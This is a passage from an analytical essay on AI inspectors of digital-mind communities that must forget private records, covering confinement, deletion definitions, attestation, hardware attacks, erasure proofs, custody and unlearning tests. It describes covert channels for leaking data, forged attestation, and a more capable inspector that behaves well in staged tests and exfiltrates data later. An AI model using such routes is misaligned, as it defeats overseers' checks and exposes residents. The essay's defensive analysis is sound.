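The parties could reduce their dependence on any one inspector by using five, each from a company in a different country. A short program would collect their verdicts and release only the majority verdict. A single corrupt inspector could then change the result only if the other four were evenly split. Sending a signal at any chosen time would take three corrupt inspectors that responded to the same secret trigger. The parties might even accept some models whose weights they could not examine, which would make it harder for the community to practise fooling those models.

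This protection depends on the suppliers not colluding and on their inspectors being different enough. If five inspectors were built on the same model, anyone who had tampered with that model would control all five votes.

Shared mistakes are a problem even if everyone is honest. If each inspector were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Anderson shows how badly this sort of calculation can go wrong. If their errors were independent, five people who each miss a problem one time in ten would all miss it only once in 100,000 cases. Yet in 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana after a series of people skipped or botched their checks. Anderson attributes this to people slacking off when they rely on others to check. Inspectors that run separately avoid that problem,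 but models trained on much the same text may misread the same threat in the same way.

The voting program also has to keep the individual votes secret. Publishing all five would raise the maximum leak from one bit to five and let a corrupt inspector send one bit through its own vote. The program should sign the verdict itself and release it at a fixed time, because an inspector that could delay the result could use the delay as a signal. All five inspectors would also have read everything, and each would have to forget it.

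## What an inspector must forget and where traces remain

An inspector that deletes its copy of the community's records may still have a summary of them in a notes file, or may have sent some of them to another program. The parties therefore need a definition of forgetting that covers more than the records themselves.

### Confining a program

A tax program could calculate a customer's tax correctly and also pass the customer's private data to the program's owner. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a program from leaking what its customers give it, and named this the *confinement problem*.

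Lampson starts by requiring a confined program to be memoryless, or what engineers would now call stateless. It can't preserve information within itself from one call to the next. Otherwise it could collect a customer's data and hand the data over the next time its owner used the program.

A memoryless program can still leak information while it runs. It could write to a file in its owner's directory, send the owner a message, or create a temporary file that the owner reads before the program deletes it. The same could happen in an inspection, and erasing everything at the end doesn't protect information that someone has already copied.

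Of the leaks on Lampson's list, the bill most resembles a verdict. The program's owner has to see the bill to get paid, so a dishonest program could encode the customer's data in the amount. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To close it completely, the customer would have to set the bill, and the owner could only accept or refuse the job. The parties to an inspection could likewise agree on a price and a duration in advance, but not on the verdict, so the verdict remains a possible leak.

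Lampson's simplest rule is that a confined program must never call another program. This is impractical because almost every program relies on an operating system. A more workable rule is that the customer must either trust each program that the confined program calls or confine it too. Lampson also observed that confinement constrains how a program runs, and that any program can run under it. An ordinary model can therefore serve as an amnesic inspector if the system around it keeps nothing.

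### As if the data had never arrived

Lampson's rules cover the routes by which information can escape, but they don't include a test for whether something left behind still contains any. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) proposes one for companies that have to delete a user's data. It compares the real world, where a user gives a company data and later has it deleted, with an ideal world where the user never contacts the company. The deletion succeeds if nobody can tell the two worlds apart by examining the company's memory and everything everyone else has received from it.

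More precisely, let *T* be any procedure that examines this evidence and outputs 1 or 0. The definition requires that

|Pr[*T*(real) = 1] − Pr[*T*(ideal) = 1]| ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is negligibly small.

If a company stores files one after another and erases one from the middle, the gap reveals the file's size and perhaps its owner. Garg and colleagues therefore recommend *history-independent* storage, whose layout depends only on its current contents. Their definition of deletion also covers anything the company derived from the data, which they think goes further than European data protection law. For an inspector, that would include its notes and summaries.

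No useful inspection can meet this definition, because the outside party is supposed to learn something. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, point out that a single bit leaked to anyone else is enough to tell the two worlds apart. They propose a weaker definition, borrowing an idea from zero-knowledge proofs. It uses a program, called a *simulator*, that is given only what everyone other than the user and the company has seen. If the simulator can convincingly imitate the company's memory, then the company has retained nothing that those others couldn't have worked out for themselves.

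This adapts well to inspections. An inspector has forgotten if someone who knew only the verdict and the public rules could produce a convincing imitation of everything that remains outside the community. If *L* is everything that remains, *v* is the verdict and *r* is the rules, there must be a simulator *S* such that, for every test *T*,

|Pr[*T*(*L*) = 1] − Pr[*T*(*S*(*v*, *r*)) = 1]| ≤ *ε*.

Two communities that receive the same verdict under the same rules should therefore leave the same traces. Suppose one has 1,000 residents, the other has 10,000, and both pass. If the host charges by the hour, the larger community's bill will be higher, and anyone who sees the bill will learn something that isn't in the verdict. The parties could solve this by paying a fixed price or by making the number of residents public.

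### Where traces remain

Garg and colleagues note that a company can't delete data if it doesn't know where the data are, so it has to keep track from the beginning. An AI inspector could leave traces in at least eight places:

| Place | What could remain | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Context and cached computation | Text the model has read, and intermediate results that the software saves to avoid processing the text again | Ending the session and wiping the cache |
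| Accelerator memory | Data from the last task, still in the graphics chip | Overwriting the memory or cutting the power |
| Saved notes | Summaries, search indexes and temporary files | Deleting them, or never letting them leave protected memory |
| Logs | Error reports, crash files, network records and bills | Switching off unnecessary logs and fixing the size and form of the rest |
| Backups | Old copies of the notes, the logs or the whole machine | Excluding the inspector from backups, or destroying the only key to them |
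| Updated weights | Anything the model learned from the records | Restoring the original weights |
| Other agents and services | Whatever the inspector sent them | Making them forget too |
| The verdict | The agreed answer and anything hidden in it | Nothing, once the outside party has it |

Cached computation is easy to overlook because it isn't a copy of the text. As a model reads, the software saves intermediate results for each token, and some services keep these for a while in case another request begins with the same words. If several customers shared the cache, one could submit a guess at a resident's message and see whether an unusually fast response suggested that the model had already read it.

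Accelerator memory has been a weak point in practice. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that protected graphics chips such as Nvidia's H100 had no way to keep data in their own memory confidential, as protected processors can, or to guarantee statelessness. Operators had to isolate the machine and switch it off and on between tasks, which is expensive.

Backups can preserve the inspector's notes even when deletion works correctly. If the host copies the whole machine at noon and the inspector erases its notes at one o'clock, the notes survive in the noon copy. A TEE helps because a copy of encrypted memory should be unreadable once the chip has destroyed the key.

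If the inspector consults other agents, the data it shares are forgotten only if those agents forget them too. Garg and colleagues give the example of a small storage company that rents space from a larger one. The small company can pass on a customer's deletion request, but the data will disappear only if the larger company also deletes them. An inspector that sends residents' messages to a model at an AI company, as in Rowstron's remote mode, is in the small company's position. The TEE may erase its copy on schedule while the AI company still has the messages in a log.

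### Not storing, deleting and unlearning

An inspector doesn't have to erase information it never stored. A program that counts overridden pauses can read the log one entry at a time and keep only a running total, so at the end it has only that number to erase. An AI inspector can't work entirely this way, because it has to hold a good deal of text in its context to judge whether a remark was a threat. But it can run on a machine with no permanent storage, so everything it wrote down is erased when the machine is switched off.

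Deleting something from permanent storage is harder. Someone has to find every copy, and deleting a file often removes only the computer's record of where it was, leaving the contents on the disk until something overwrites them. One solution is to encrypt everything before storing it and destroy the key later. The inspector then has to reliably erase only one short key and can ignore the scattered copies.

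Removing what a model has learned is called *machine unlearning*. It is much harder than deleting a file because each training example slightly changes a huge number of weights, and no single weight contains a particular record. Garg and colleagues cite evidence that some models memorise their training data, so changed weights could contain a resident's messages in a form that nobody would recognise by looking at the weights.

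Engineers also can't simply subtract the change that a record caused, because every later change depended on it. For example, suppose a toy model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number in its training data. If the data is 8 and then 4, the weight moves to 4 and stays there. The 8 caused a change of 4, and subtracting that gives 0. But without the 8, the weight would have moved from 0 to 2. Starting again without the 8 is easy when there are only two examples, but with billions of weights and trillions of tokens, it could mean repeating most of an extremely expensive training run.

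Some simpler methods have shortcuts. Garg and colleagues mention efficient procedures for *k*-means clustering, which sorts data into groups around averages. They also show that if a company computes a result with differential privacy, it needn't update the result when someone withdraws their data, because no individual's data affected it much. This works only if the company doesn't have to delete too much, but an inspected community would want the inspector to forget all its records at once. For large language models, the available methods are mostly approximate, and it is hard to test whether they worked.

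Designers freeze the model's weights to avoid having to work out what information a changed model retains. Shumailov and colleagues propose barring the model from changing its own state. The parties can then check that the weights haven't changed.

An inspector with frozen weights can't learn from experience, so a trick that fooled it once may fool it every time. The parties could train a better version between inspections, but only on public or invented cases.

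Statelessness has benefits besides privacy. According to Shumailov and colleagues, a model that retains nothing can't discriminate against someone because of an earlier encounter. Rowstron adds that a malicious instruction in one session can't influence the next.

### Forgetting the evidence

Lampson noted that a customer who receives a wrong answer can use it as evidence when demanding compensation. An outside party that receives a false "pass" has no such evidence, because the word alone doesn't show that it is false. If the inspector has erased its reasoning, nobody can find the mistake. Garg and colleagues give an example of a similar conflict in ordinary data protection, where a company has to keep a payment record because it is evidence in a trial, even though the customer wants it deleted.

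Rowstron's design favours accountability. The inspector's encrypted log, which only the community can open, is kept after the inspection. The community also keeps an *evidence locker*, a record of every message exchanged, and can add entries but not remove them. *Auditor in a box* also stores encrypted records, but these are the raw records awaiting inspection.

Whether an encrypted log counts as forgotten depends on how much computing power is available to someone trying to read it. Garg and colleagues' definition has a strong version, in which the tester has unlimited computing power, and a weaker one, in which the tester has a realistic amount. An encrypted log can satisfy the weaker version because a tester without the key cannot distinguish it from encrypted gibberish of the same length. It fails the strong version because a tester with unlimited computing power could still extract the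 information. In practice, the log stays private only while the key is secret and the cipher remains unbroken.

Keys leak for ordinary reasons, such as theft or a careless employee. Ciphers fail less often, but they can fail without warning. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The announcement therefore gives no reason to think that anyone can read a particular inspection log today. But the companies also pointed out that the weaknesses had always existed, so some data encrypted years ago were less safe than anyone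 knew.

An attacker can save encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already doing this, in an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Using the newer standards would be sensible, but they may not last forever either. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that separate research left Anthropic somewhat less confident in the long-term strength of the mathematics behind two of them, although it found no practical way to break them.

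If a cipher weakens, the community can re-encrypt its own copy of the log with a stronger one, but not the outside party's copy or any stolen copy. Digital minds might live for a very long time, so a log that describes them could still be dangerous in a hundred years.

### What to keep for a dispute

Each party can keep less than a full encrypted log. How much they need depends on what they might later dispute. In the example inspection, the inspector failed the community because a supervisor had taken a project away from a resident who paused. The community might reply that the project had already been cancelled. In another case, the community might pass, and a resident who left a year later might describe abuse that the inspector should have found.

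The outside party could keep only a hash of the log and delete everything else. If the community produced the log in a dispute, the hash would show whether anyone had altered it. A hash is much safer to hold than ciphertext. If the parties mix in a secret random number, even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't reconstruct a long log from a 256-bit hash. But if the community had thrown the log away, the outside party couldn't recover it from the hash and could prove only that a log had once existed.

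If the community keeps the log, it can dispute an unfair fail. The log is less useful to outsiders who doubt a pass, because a community that had deceived the inspector would not want to reveal how. Rowstron expects a community to open its evidence locker only if compelled, for example in a legal case, so this arrangement works only if a court or treaty body has the power to compel it.

A readable log could also endanger residents. The community's government already has the messages the inspector read, but the log would show which of them persuaded the inspector that something was wrong. A government that mistreats its residents could use the log to find out who had complained. For a welfare inspection, it would be safer to encrypt the log so that opening it required both the community and an independent body.

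The parties could delete the log after a fixed time, for example by keeping it encrypted for 90 days and then destroying the key. The community would have time to challenge the fail, but the log would be gone before the former resident came forward. A two-year limit would preserve the evidence in both cases but leave the log exposed for eight times as long. Destroying the key also doesn't protect the log if someone has copied the key, or if someone has kept the ciphertext and the cipher is later broken.

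These measures work better together. The community could hold the log under a shared key with a two-year limit, while the outside party held only the hash. Both sides could then use the log in a dispute, and a future weakness in the cipher would expose only copies that had leaked from the community.

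## What could show that an inspector has forgotten

The community needs evidence that nothing remains except what the parties agreed to keep for a dispute. Questioning the inspector can't provide it, because an inspector that has forgotten a resident's diary and one that remembers it but lies will both say they know nothing about it. Even if the inspector has forgotten the diary, a copy of the inspector that remembers it may still exist, because anyone can copy ordinary digital data perfectly, and deleting the original doesn't affect the copy.

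Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, use game theory to study what agents could gain from a credible promise to forget. In one example, a spy wants to sell a list of names to a buyer who won't pay without checking it. Once the buyer has read the list, he has no reason to pay. If he could commit to forgetting the names unless the sale went ahead, the two could trade. The commitment only works if the seller believes it, and Schlegel and Sun note that a software agent could keep hidden copies unless some technology prevents this.

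The parties cannot search everywhere for a copy of what the inspector saw. They can only list the routes by which a copy could have left and show that none of them was used. This evidence does not rule out a copy that left by a route missing from the list.

### Attested code that keeps nothing

The most practical evidence is remote attestation, in which a chip reports that the machine is running a published program that stores nothing. The报告 arrives before the inspector has read anything, so it supports a prediction that the program will forget but can't confirm that it did. If the host freezes the machine halfway through, a clean-up step at the end of the program may never run. A better design keeps everything in encrypted memory from the start, so the data become unreadable whenever the machine stops.

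Companies already run services on this principle. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple designed the servers to use each request only to answer it and then delete it, and gave its staff no way to log in and read it. Apple also publishes the servers' software and lists it in a public log, and a phone will send a request only to a server whose attested software appears in that log. Gloria Z describes similar designs from WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil, and points out that an auditor would make nearly the same checks as a customer's phone does.

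These services try to prevent a dishonest operator from picking out one customer and sending that person's requests to a compromised machine. A phone user can hide among millions of others. An inspection lacks this protection because the host would know which machine was inspecting the community.

Attestation can also miss problems even if the chip works perfectly. If the measurement covers the program but not its settings, a host could start the approved inspector with detailed logging switched on. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised gaps of this kind when it audited WhatsApp's design. The measurement describes the machine at launch, so an attacker who took over the operating system afterwards could swap parts of the program without changing the measurement. Tinfoil's remedy is a small program that runs first, enforces a fixed list of settings, and adds the results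 of checks on attached devices, such as graphics chips, to the signed report.

Another gap is that people read source code, but the chip measures the version that other software has translated for the processor to run. If two translations of the same source differ slightly, the community can't easily tell whether the difference is harmless or planted. Designers therefore aim for reproducible builds, in which everyone who translates the same source gets an identical result.

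A report also covers only one virtual machine, and the host could run a second one without safeguards beside it. The second machine couldn't read the inspector's memory, but it could keep any records sent to it by mistake. To prevent this, the community should encrypt its records so that only the attested program can open them.

Careful engineering can close most of these gaps, but it can't help much if the chip's own signature is worthless.

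### Attacks on the hardware

Chip makers designed TEEs mainly to keep out hostile software, but a person who can open the computer's case can attack the hardware. In autumn 2025, researchers published three such attacks within about a month. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes two of them: WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and Birmingham. Both use an interposer, a small device placed on the connection to a memory chip that can watch or alter the data passing through. The equipment cost between $50 and $1,000.

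Those attacks worked only on an older type of memory, but the third, TEE.fail, works on the current type. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), it takes three minutes and requires physical access and control of the operating system, both of which a host already has. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics chips, because that attestation depends on a protected virtual machine on the main processor.

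A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk notes that TEE.fail can extract the keys that sign attestation reports. A host with such a key could forge a report showing the approved inspector's measurement. The community would trust the report and send its records to an ordinary computer that kept everything. The host could still run the real inspector on the records and return a correct verdict, so the community would have no reason to suspect theft.

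According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to resist attacks requiring physical access. That may be reasonable for a business renting computers from a large cloud company, which has locked cages, cameras and a reputation to protect. It is much less reassuring if the host is the party that wants the secrets. In June 2026, Gloria Z still considered this way of extracting keys relatively easy for a government trying to cheat on a treaty.

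Other flaws need no access to the wiring. Unmitigated Risk records that in February 2025 Google found a weakness in how AMD chips checked signatures on their microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. An attacker could use this weakness to load malicious microcode. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, but the update can't recover secrets that have already leaked. If an inspection ran on a vulnerable chip, its attestation report would now be doubtful, even though it would have looked sound at the time.

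Attestation is therefore good evidence that an inspector has forgotten if the host is at worst careless, but poor evidence if the host is determined to cheat. If the community hosts the machine itself, physical attacks by the host no longer threaten the community's secrets, because the secrets are the host's own. The community could still use such attacks to forge a verdict.

### Filling the memory with noise

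A *proof of secure erasure* needs no secret key in the chip. Perito and Tsudik's 2010 paper, *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed the method for clearing malicious software from cheap devices such as wireless sensors, and also suggested using it to erase sensitive data.

In the simplest version, a verifier generates and sends the device enough random bits to fill its writable memory. The device stores them all and sends them back only after the last one has arrived. If the returned bits match, the device had no room for anything else. A small program in read-only memory, which an attacker can't alter, receives and returns the bits.

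Suppose the device has *n* bits of memory and secretly keeps *k* bits of old data. Only *n* − *k* bits are left for the noise, and they can be in at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different states. Each state leads to one reply, so the device can give at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different replies. The verifier chose one of 2ⁿ equally likely strings, so the chance that the device can return the right one is at most

2ⁿ⁻ᵏ / 2ⁿ = 2⁻ᵏ.

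Compressing the noise doesn't help, because random data have no pattern to exploit. A device that keeps 10 bits has at most one chance in 1,024 of passing. If it keeps a 20-letter message (160 bits), the chance is too small to matter. A device that keeps a single bit can pass half the time, but repeating the test ten times with fresh noise cuts that chance to one in 1,024.

This result doesn't depend on any cipher or on how much computing power the cheat has, but the verifier must know exactly how much memory the device has. Suppose the inspector's computer officially has 1,000 gigabytes and someone has added a hidden chip with one more, which is enough for well over 100 million words of plain text. The computer can put the noise in the official memory and the community's records in the hidden chip, and it will pass every time.

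The device must also have no outside help, or it could send the noise to an accomplice, keep its secrets, and fetch the noise back when the verifier asked. Perito and Tsudik assume radio silence and suggest jamming the device's radio to enforce it. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, allow a distant accomplice. Their verifier requests randomly chosen blocks of memory and times each reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a one-microsecond limit on each reply rules out help from more than 150 metres away.

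Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, compared seven erasure protocols on three small devices and found that none was best in every setting. In their example of the timed approach, 71 timed questions are enough for the verifier to establish that a device with 8 kilobytes of memory has erased 90% of it, with at most a one in 1,000 chance of successful cheating. The other 10%, about 800 bytes, is enough for a short letter.

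Shortcuts can weaken the test in the same way. Sending all the noise back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik let the device return a short checksum instead. An ordinary hash would be unsafe, because the device could compute it as the noise arrived and store nothing. Their checksum requires a key, which is the last piece of noise to arrive.

To save more time, the device can compute the checksum on only a sample of its memory. Perito and Tsudik give the example of checking 512 blocks out of 5,120 when the device has failed to overwrite 1% of them. Their formula gives a 99.4% chance of catching this, although the paper prints 99.94%. Those odds may be good enough for detecting malicious software that needs a lot of space. But an inspector that kept one block of 128 bytes, enough for a name and an accusation, would go undetected 90% of the time.

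AI computers have far more memory than a sensor. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design and estimates that wiping the working memory of one GB200 compute tray, a unit of a large Nvidia AI server, would take about 43 minutes. Wiping its disks as well could take more than 24 hours. One drive in the tests was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged only about 160 once its fast cache filled. An inspector that ran without disks would avoid most of this delay.

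The computer generates the noise from a short seed, which avoids sending it all over a network. Missing pieces are slow to recompute, so a computer that hadn't stored them would miss the deadline. The noise has to fill all the memory at once, or the computer could move its secrets to avoid the wipe. The estimate allows one millisecond per reply, but *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives about one or two microseconds for fetching data from a neighbouring machine over a fast network. The computer could therefore fetch missing noise from another machine in time, unless somebody unplugged the network cables or set a much shorter limit.

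The computer also can't overwrite the software it is using to carry out the wipe. samdorey expects to get the unwiped part below one gibibyte, slightly more than a gigabyte. That is a tiny share of the machine, but it could still hold a detailed summary of every resident. For now, an erasure proof can show that an AI inspector has lost most of what it read, but it can't rule out that the inspector kept a few well-chosen notes. It also can't show whether copies left the machine before the wipe began.

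### Keeping the machine

The community can keep the machine on site instead of proving that it is clean before it leaves. The inspector works in a room that the community controls, and only the verdict comes out. The community then wipes, stores or destroys the hardware. Hidden memory matters much less, because its contents stay in the building or are destroyed with the hardware.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies this idea to treaties between rival governments, and assumes the governments will never trust the same advanced chip. The inspection runs inside the inspected party's own data centre, on machines with no ordinary network connection to the outside. At least three sets of computers do the same work, one trusted by the inspected party, one by the outside party and one by a third party. They must agree before any answer leaves. The inspected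 party can therefore confirm that the outside party's computer is sending only the agreed answer.

Even a correct answer could carry a hidden message in the precise colour or timing of the light pulses that transmit it along an optical fibre. To remove any such message, the inspected party's own equipment turns the light into an electrical signal and back into light, and sets the timing of the new pulses. A simple glass splitter returns a copy to the outside party's computer, which can check that nobody changed the answer. A corrupt computer could still leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the parties need to set a limit on faults.

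Computers also give off radio waves and sound, and their power use varies as they work. A corrupt inspector could use any of these to send a message. Shielding, power-line filters and jamming all help, but according to the same overview, holding such leaks below a kilobit per second is much more achievable than stopping them completely. At one kilobit per second, an inspector could send 450,000 bytes in an hour, about the length of a novel. The room where it reads private records therefore needs much stricter protection than an ordinary data centre. That protection may be affordable, because the equipment could fit in as few as three racks.

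When the inspection ends, the community can switch everything off. Most working memory soon loses its contents without power, but traces can last for seconds or minutes, and longer if someone chills the chips. Disks keep their contents indefinitely. The community should therefore remove any batteries, leave the machine off for a while under guard, and destroy anything that can store data permanently.

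Custody still depends on people. A technician could leave with a memory card, or a guard could sell the machine before anyone destroys it. The overview suggests recording who enters and what they touch, and choosing inspectors with different backgrounds who watch one another.

Using custody as evidence of forgetting also assumes that the community has its own building. Digital minds need someone to own their computers, supply the power and lock the door. If the outside party does all this, custody gives the community no evidence that the inspector has forgotten. The community also has a bigger problem, because a host that can break the protection around the inspector may be able to copy the residents directly.

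### Deletion that physics can certify

An unknown quantum state, unlike ordinary data, cannot be copied perfectly. Broadbent and Islam (2020) used this in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* to design encrypted messages that a recipient can prove they have deleted.

The sender prepares a row of quantum particles, such as photons, and stores a random bit in each, using one of two methods that we can call upright and diagonal. Measuring a particle with the matching method reveals its bit, while measuring it with the other gives a random result and destroys the bit. The sender keeps secret which method was used for each particle. The upright bits help scramble the message, and the diagonal bits serve as traps.

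To prove deletion, the recipient measures every photon diagonally and returns the results, and the sender checks them against the traps. These measurements destroy the upright bits, so the recipient can no longer recover the message, even after obtaining the key. A recipient who measured the photons upright to save the message would have to guess the traps, and would get all *t* right with probability 2⁻ᵗ. The full proof covers every other way of cheating, and holds however much computing power the cheat has.

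However, the guarantee only covers a recipient who deletes the message before receiving the key. It doesn't cover an inspector, who has to decrypt the records to judge them and then has an ordinary copy. The scheme would suit the outside party's encrypted log better, because the outside party could prove after 90 days that it had deleted the log unread. But it would need to preserve quantum states for those 90 days, far longer than laboratory experiments have managed.

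Later work tries to get around the reading problem by combining certified deletion with homomorphic encryption, so that a computer could return an encrypted answer and then prove that it had deleted the data (Poremba, 2022, *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors*). An AI inspector built this way would have to run the whole language model on encrypted data in a quantum computer, and existing quantum computers are far too small.

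A *one-time program*, which answers one question and then can't run again, addresses a related problem. The community could put its records inside such a program and give it to the outside party, which could ask only one question without anyone having to enforce the limit. Software can't do this alone, because the outside party could copy the program before running it. *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) adds a simple imaginary device that holds two secrets, reveals whichever one the user chooses, and destroys the other. The program is an encrypted circuit, like the one that compared two companies' customers, with one of these devices for each bit of the question. Getting the keys for one question destroys keys needed for every other question.

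Schlegel and Sun say one-time programs can be achieved in theory through quantum mechanics and in practice through TEEs. But Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila (2013), whose work they cite for the quantum claim, showed that quantum information isn't enough without devices like the imaginary one. Versions that use TEEs are open to the same physical attacks as other programs in TEEs.

The size of the encrypted circuit is also a problem. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 8 billion multiplications for each token it reads or writes. If each multiplication takes about 100 logic gates and each encrypted gate takes 32 bytes, one token requires roughly 26 terabytes of encrypted circuit, and each token needs a new circuit.

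### Testing a model that has learned

If the inspector's weights are frozen, the parties can compare hashes of the weights from before and after the inspection. A match shows that this copy of the model learned nothing, although someone could have trained another copy. Tests of machine unlearning are relevant if someone trained a model on the records and now claims to have removed them from it.

One test of whether a model has forgotten a text, *membership inference*, checks whether the model assigns that text a higher probability than similar texts it has never processed. In another, the community adds invented phrases to its records and later checks whether the model can complete them. A model that fails either test has probably retained something, but a pass is much weaker evidence of forgetting, because a model can contain information that it doesn't normally reveal.

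Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested models that appeared to have unlearned a set of facts. When they retrained the models on some of those facts, accuracy on the others returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining hadn't taught the models the other facts, so most of them must still have been in the weights.

Nobody designed those models to deceive, but a dishonest owner might. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents two procedures that pass the usual checks while the model keeps information from the data it was supposed to forget. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi and colleagues, 2022) shows that different training data can lead to practically the same weights. An owner could therefore produce a plausible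 training history that leaves out the disputed records, without having unlearned anything. The paper concludes that auditors have to check how the owner carried out the unlearning, because they can't verify it from the finished model. An inspection would have to attest the training process or watch it, and both have the weaknesses described earlier.

### A much more capable inspector

An inspector much more capable than the people and minds relying on it might recognise when it was being tested. It could behave perfectly in every staged inspection and wait for a real one with information worth keeping. An honest inspector would behave the same way in the tests, so the parties couldn't tell from the tests which kind they had.

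Some of the evidence for forgetting doesn't depend on the inspector's honesty. Greater intelligence doesn't improve an inspector's 2⁻ᵏ chance of passing an erasure test without fully erasing its memory, and even a clever inspector can't remember anything once every chip that held its memory has been shredded. But it might get information out before then by exploiting a flaw in the surrounding software, persuading a guard to help, sending signals through its power consumption, or using a route nobody anticipated.

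The parties can respond by limiting what the inspector can use. They can remove unnecessary software, cut cables instead of relying on programs to block connections, and let nobody talk to the inspector while it works. They can also choose the least capable model that judges well enough, although a weaker inspector is easier for the community to fool.

The alternative is to find evidence about the inspector's aims. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman argues that it may be critical for each party to verify for itself, or through people it trusts, that an AI is honest. He suggests that rival groups could each train a model to make accurate predictions, then use *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, to find out what the model represents as true. If models from groups with opposing interests give the same answers, outsiders have good reason to believe those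 answers.

Shulman's argument is about honest advice and is less helpful for forgetting. Agreement among independent inspectors can support their verdicts, but it doesn't show that they have forgotten, because an inspector that has secretly kept a copy can give the same verdict as one that hasn't. Researchers would have to use interpretability to show that the inspector doesn't intend to keep anything, and they can't yet read a large model's aims reliably enough to do that. Confinement is therefore more important when the inspector is much more capable, and evidence about its aims can only be an additional safeguard.

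### Friendly, wary and hostile outsiders

How much evidence the community needs depends on what the outside party would do to get its secrets. A friendly outsider wouldn't steal them but might be careless. A wary one would take a copy if this were cheap and easy to deny. A hostile one would spend heavily, and might have help from a chip manufacturer or its own government. For the example community, the grounds for trust would rank roughly as follows, with 1 as the most useful:

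| Ground for trust | Friendly | Wary | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested stateless code | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Proof of secure erasure | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Physical custody | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence about the inspector's aims | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tests of unlearning | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Certified deletion and one-time programs | Not yet usable | Not yet usable | Not yet usable |

When the outsider is friendly, the main risks are a log that someone forgot to delete, an old backup or a curious employee. Attested code deals with these risks cheaply, and wiping the machine afterwards catches some mistakes. Guards and shredders would not be worth their cost.

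When dealing with a wary outsider, the community should host the machine or put it somewhere both sides can watch, because an outsider left alone with the hardware might try an attack that takes three minutes and up to $1,000 of equipment. Attestation is still useful because it helps the community confirm that the program has no unexpected way of sending data out. The erasure proof matters mainly if the machine has to go back to its owner.

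A hostile outsider might be able to forge attestation reports or tamper with chips before delivery, so the community would need the full version of custody, with shielding, its own transmitter and destruction of the hardware. Running an erasure proof before the machine leaves the room would give some protection if somebody stole it on the way to the shredder.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argues that rivals can deter cheating without preventing every attempt, as long as the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Deterrence works better against a government that has to break a treaty repeatedly than against a thief who needs to copy the residents only once and may never be caught. The community would be safer from such a thief if it limited what the inspector learns in the first place.

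## Whether outsiders can rely on the verdict

An inspector could erase everything it read and still pass a community that mistreats its residents. It might have read false records or misjudged genuine ones, and once it has forgotten them, nobody can question it about them. The outside party therefore needs its own reasons to believe the verdict.

### Records that are true and complete

In Rowstron's protocol, the community gives the inspector signed hashes of its files at the start. This fixes which files the inspector judges, but it doesn't make them accurate. If a supervisor falsely wrote "no pauses today" and the community hashed the entry that evening, the hash would still match at the inspection.

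If the computers sign each log entry as they write it, false records are harder to produce. Missing records are a more difficult problem, because an undeclared computer has no log to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al.) explains that inspectors usually start with what a party has declared, which gives them a limited number of concrete claims to check, and search separately for omissions and contradictions.

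They can also limit how much could be hidden by accounting for a scarce resource that any hidden activity would need, such as computing power. Suppose the community's chips could run 1,200 minds at normal speed, and the declared residents use enough capacity for 1,000. At most 200 undeclared minds could run on those chips at that speed, though more could run slowly. Harack and colleagues caution that secret chip production would make such accounts misleading.

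*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats undeclared work in known data centres as a separate problem from hidden data centres. For known data centres, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that hashes everything entering or leaving. The owner keeps the data, and an auditor later picks hashes at random and has a secure facility check the data behind them. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and the auditor checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

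1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With 3,200 checks, the auditor has a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports one record in 1,000, however many records there are.

This method suits a treaty on AI development better than it suits a welfare floor. Secret AI work is mainly useful if someone can get the results out, and the device is meant to stop results from leaving unnoticed. But someone could mistreat a mind without sending anything out of the building. Random sampling is also weaker when a single violation matters. If one of 1,000 residents is being mistreated, an inspector who checks 100 at random has a 10% chance of finding that resident.

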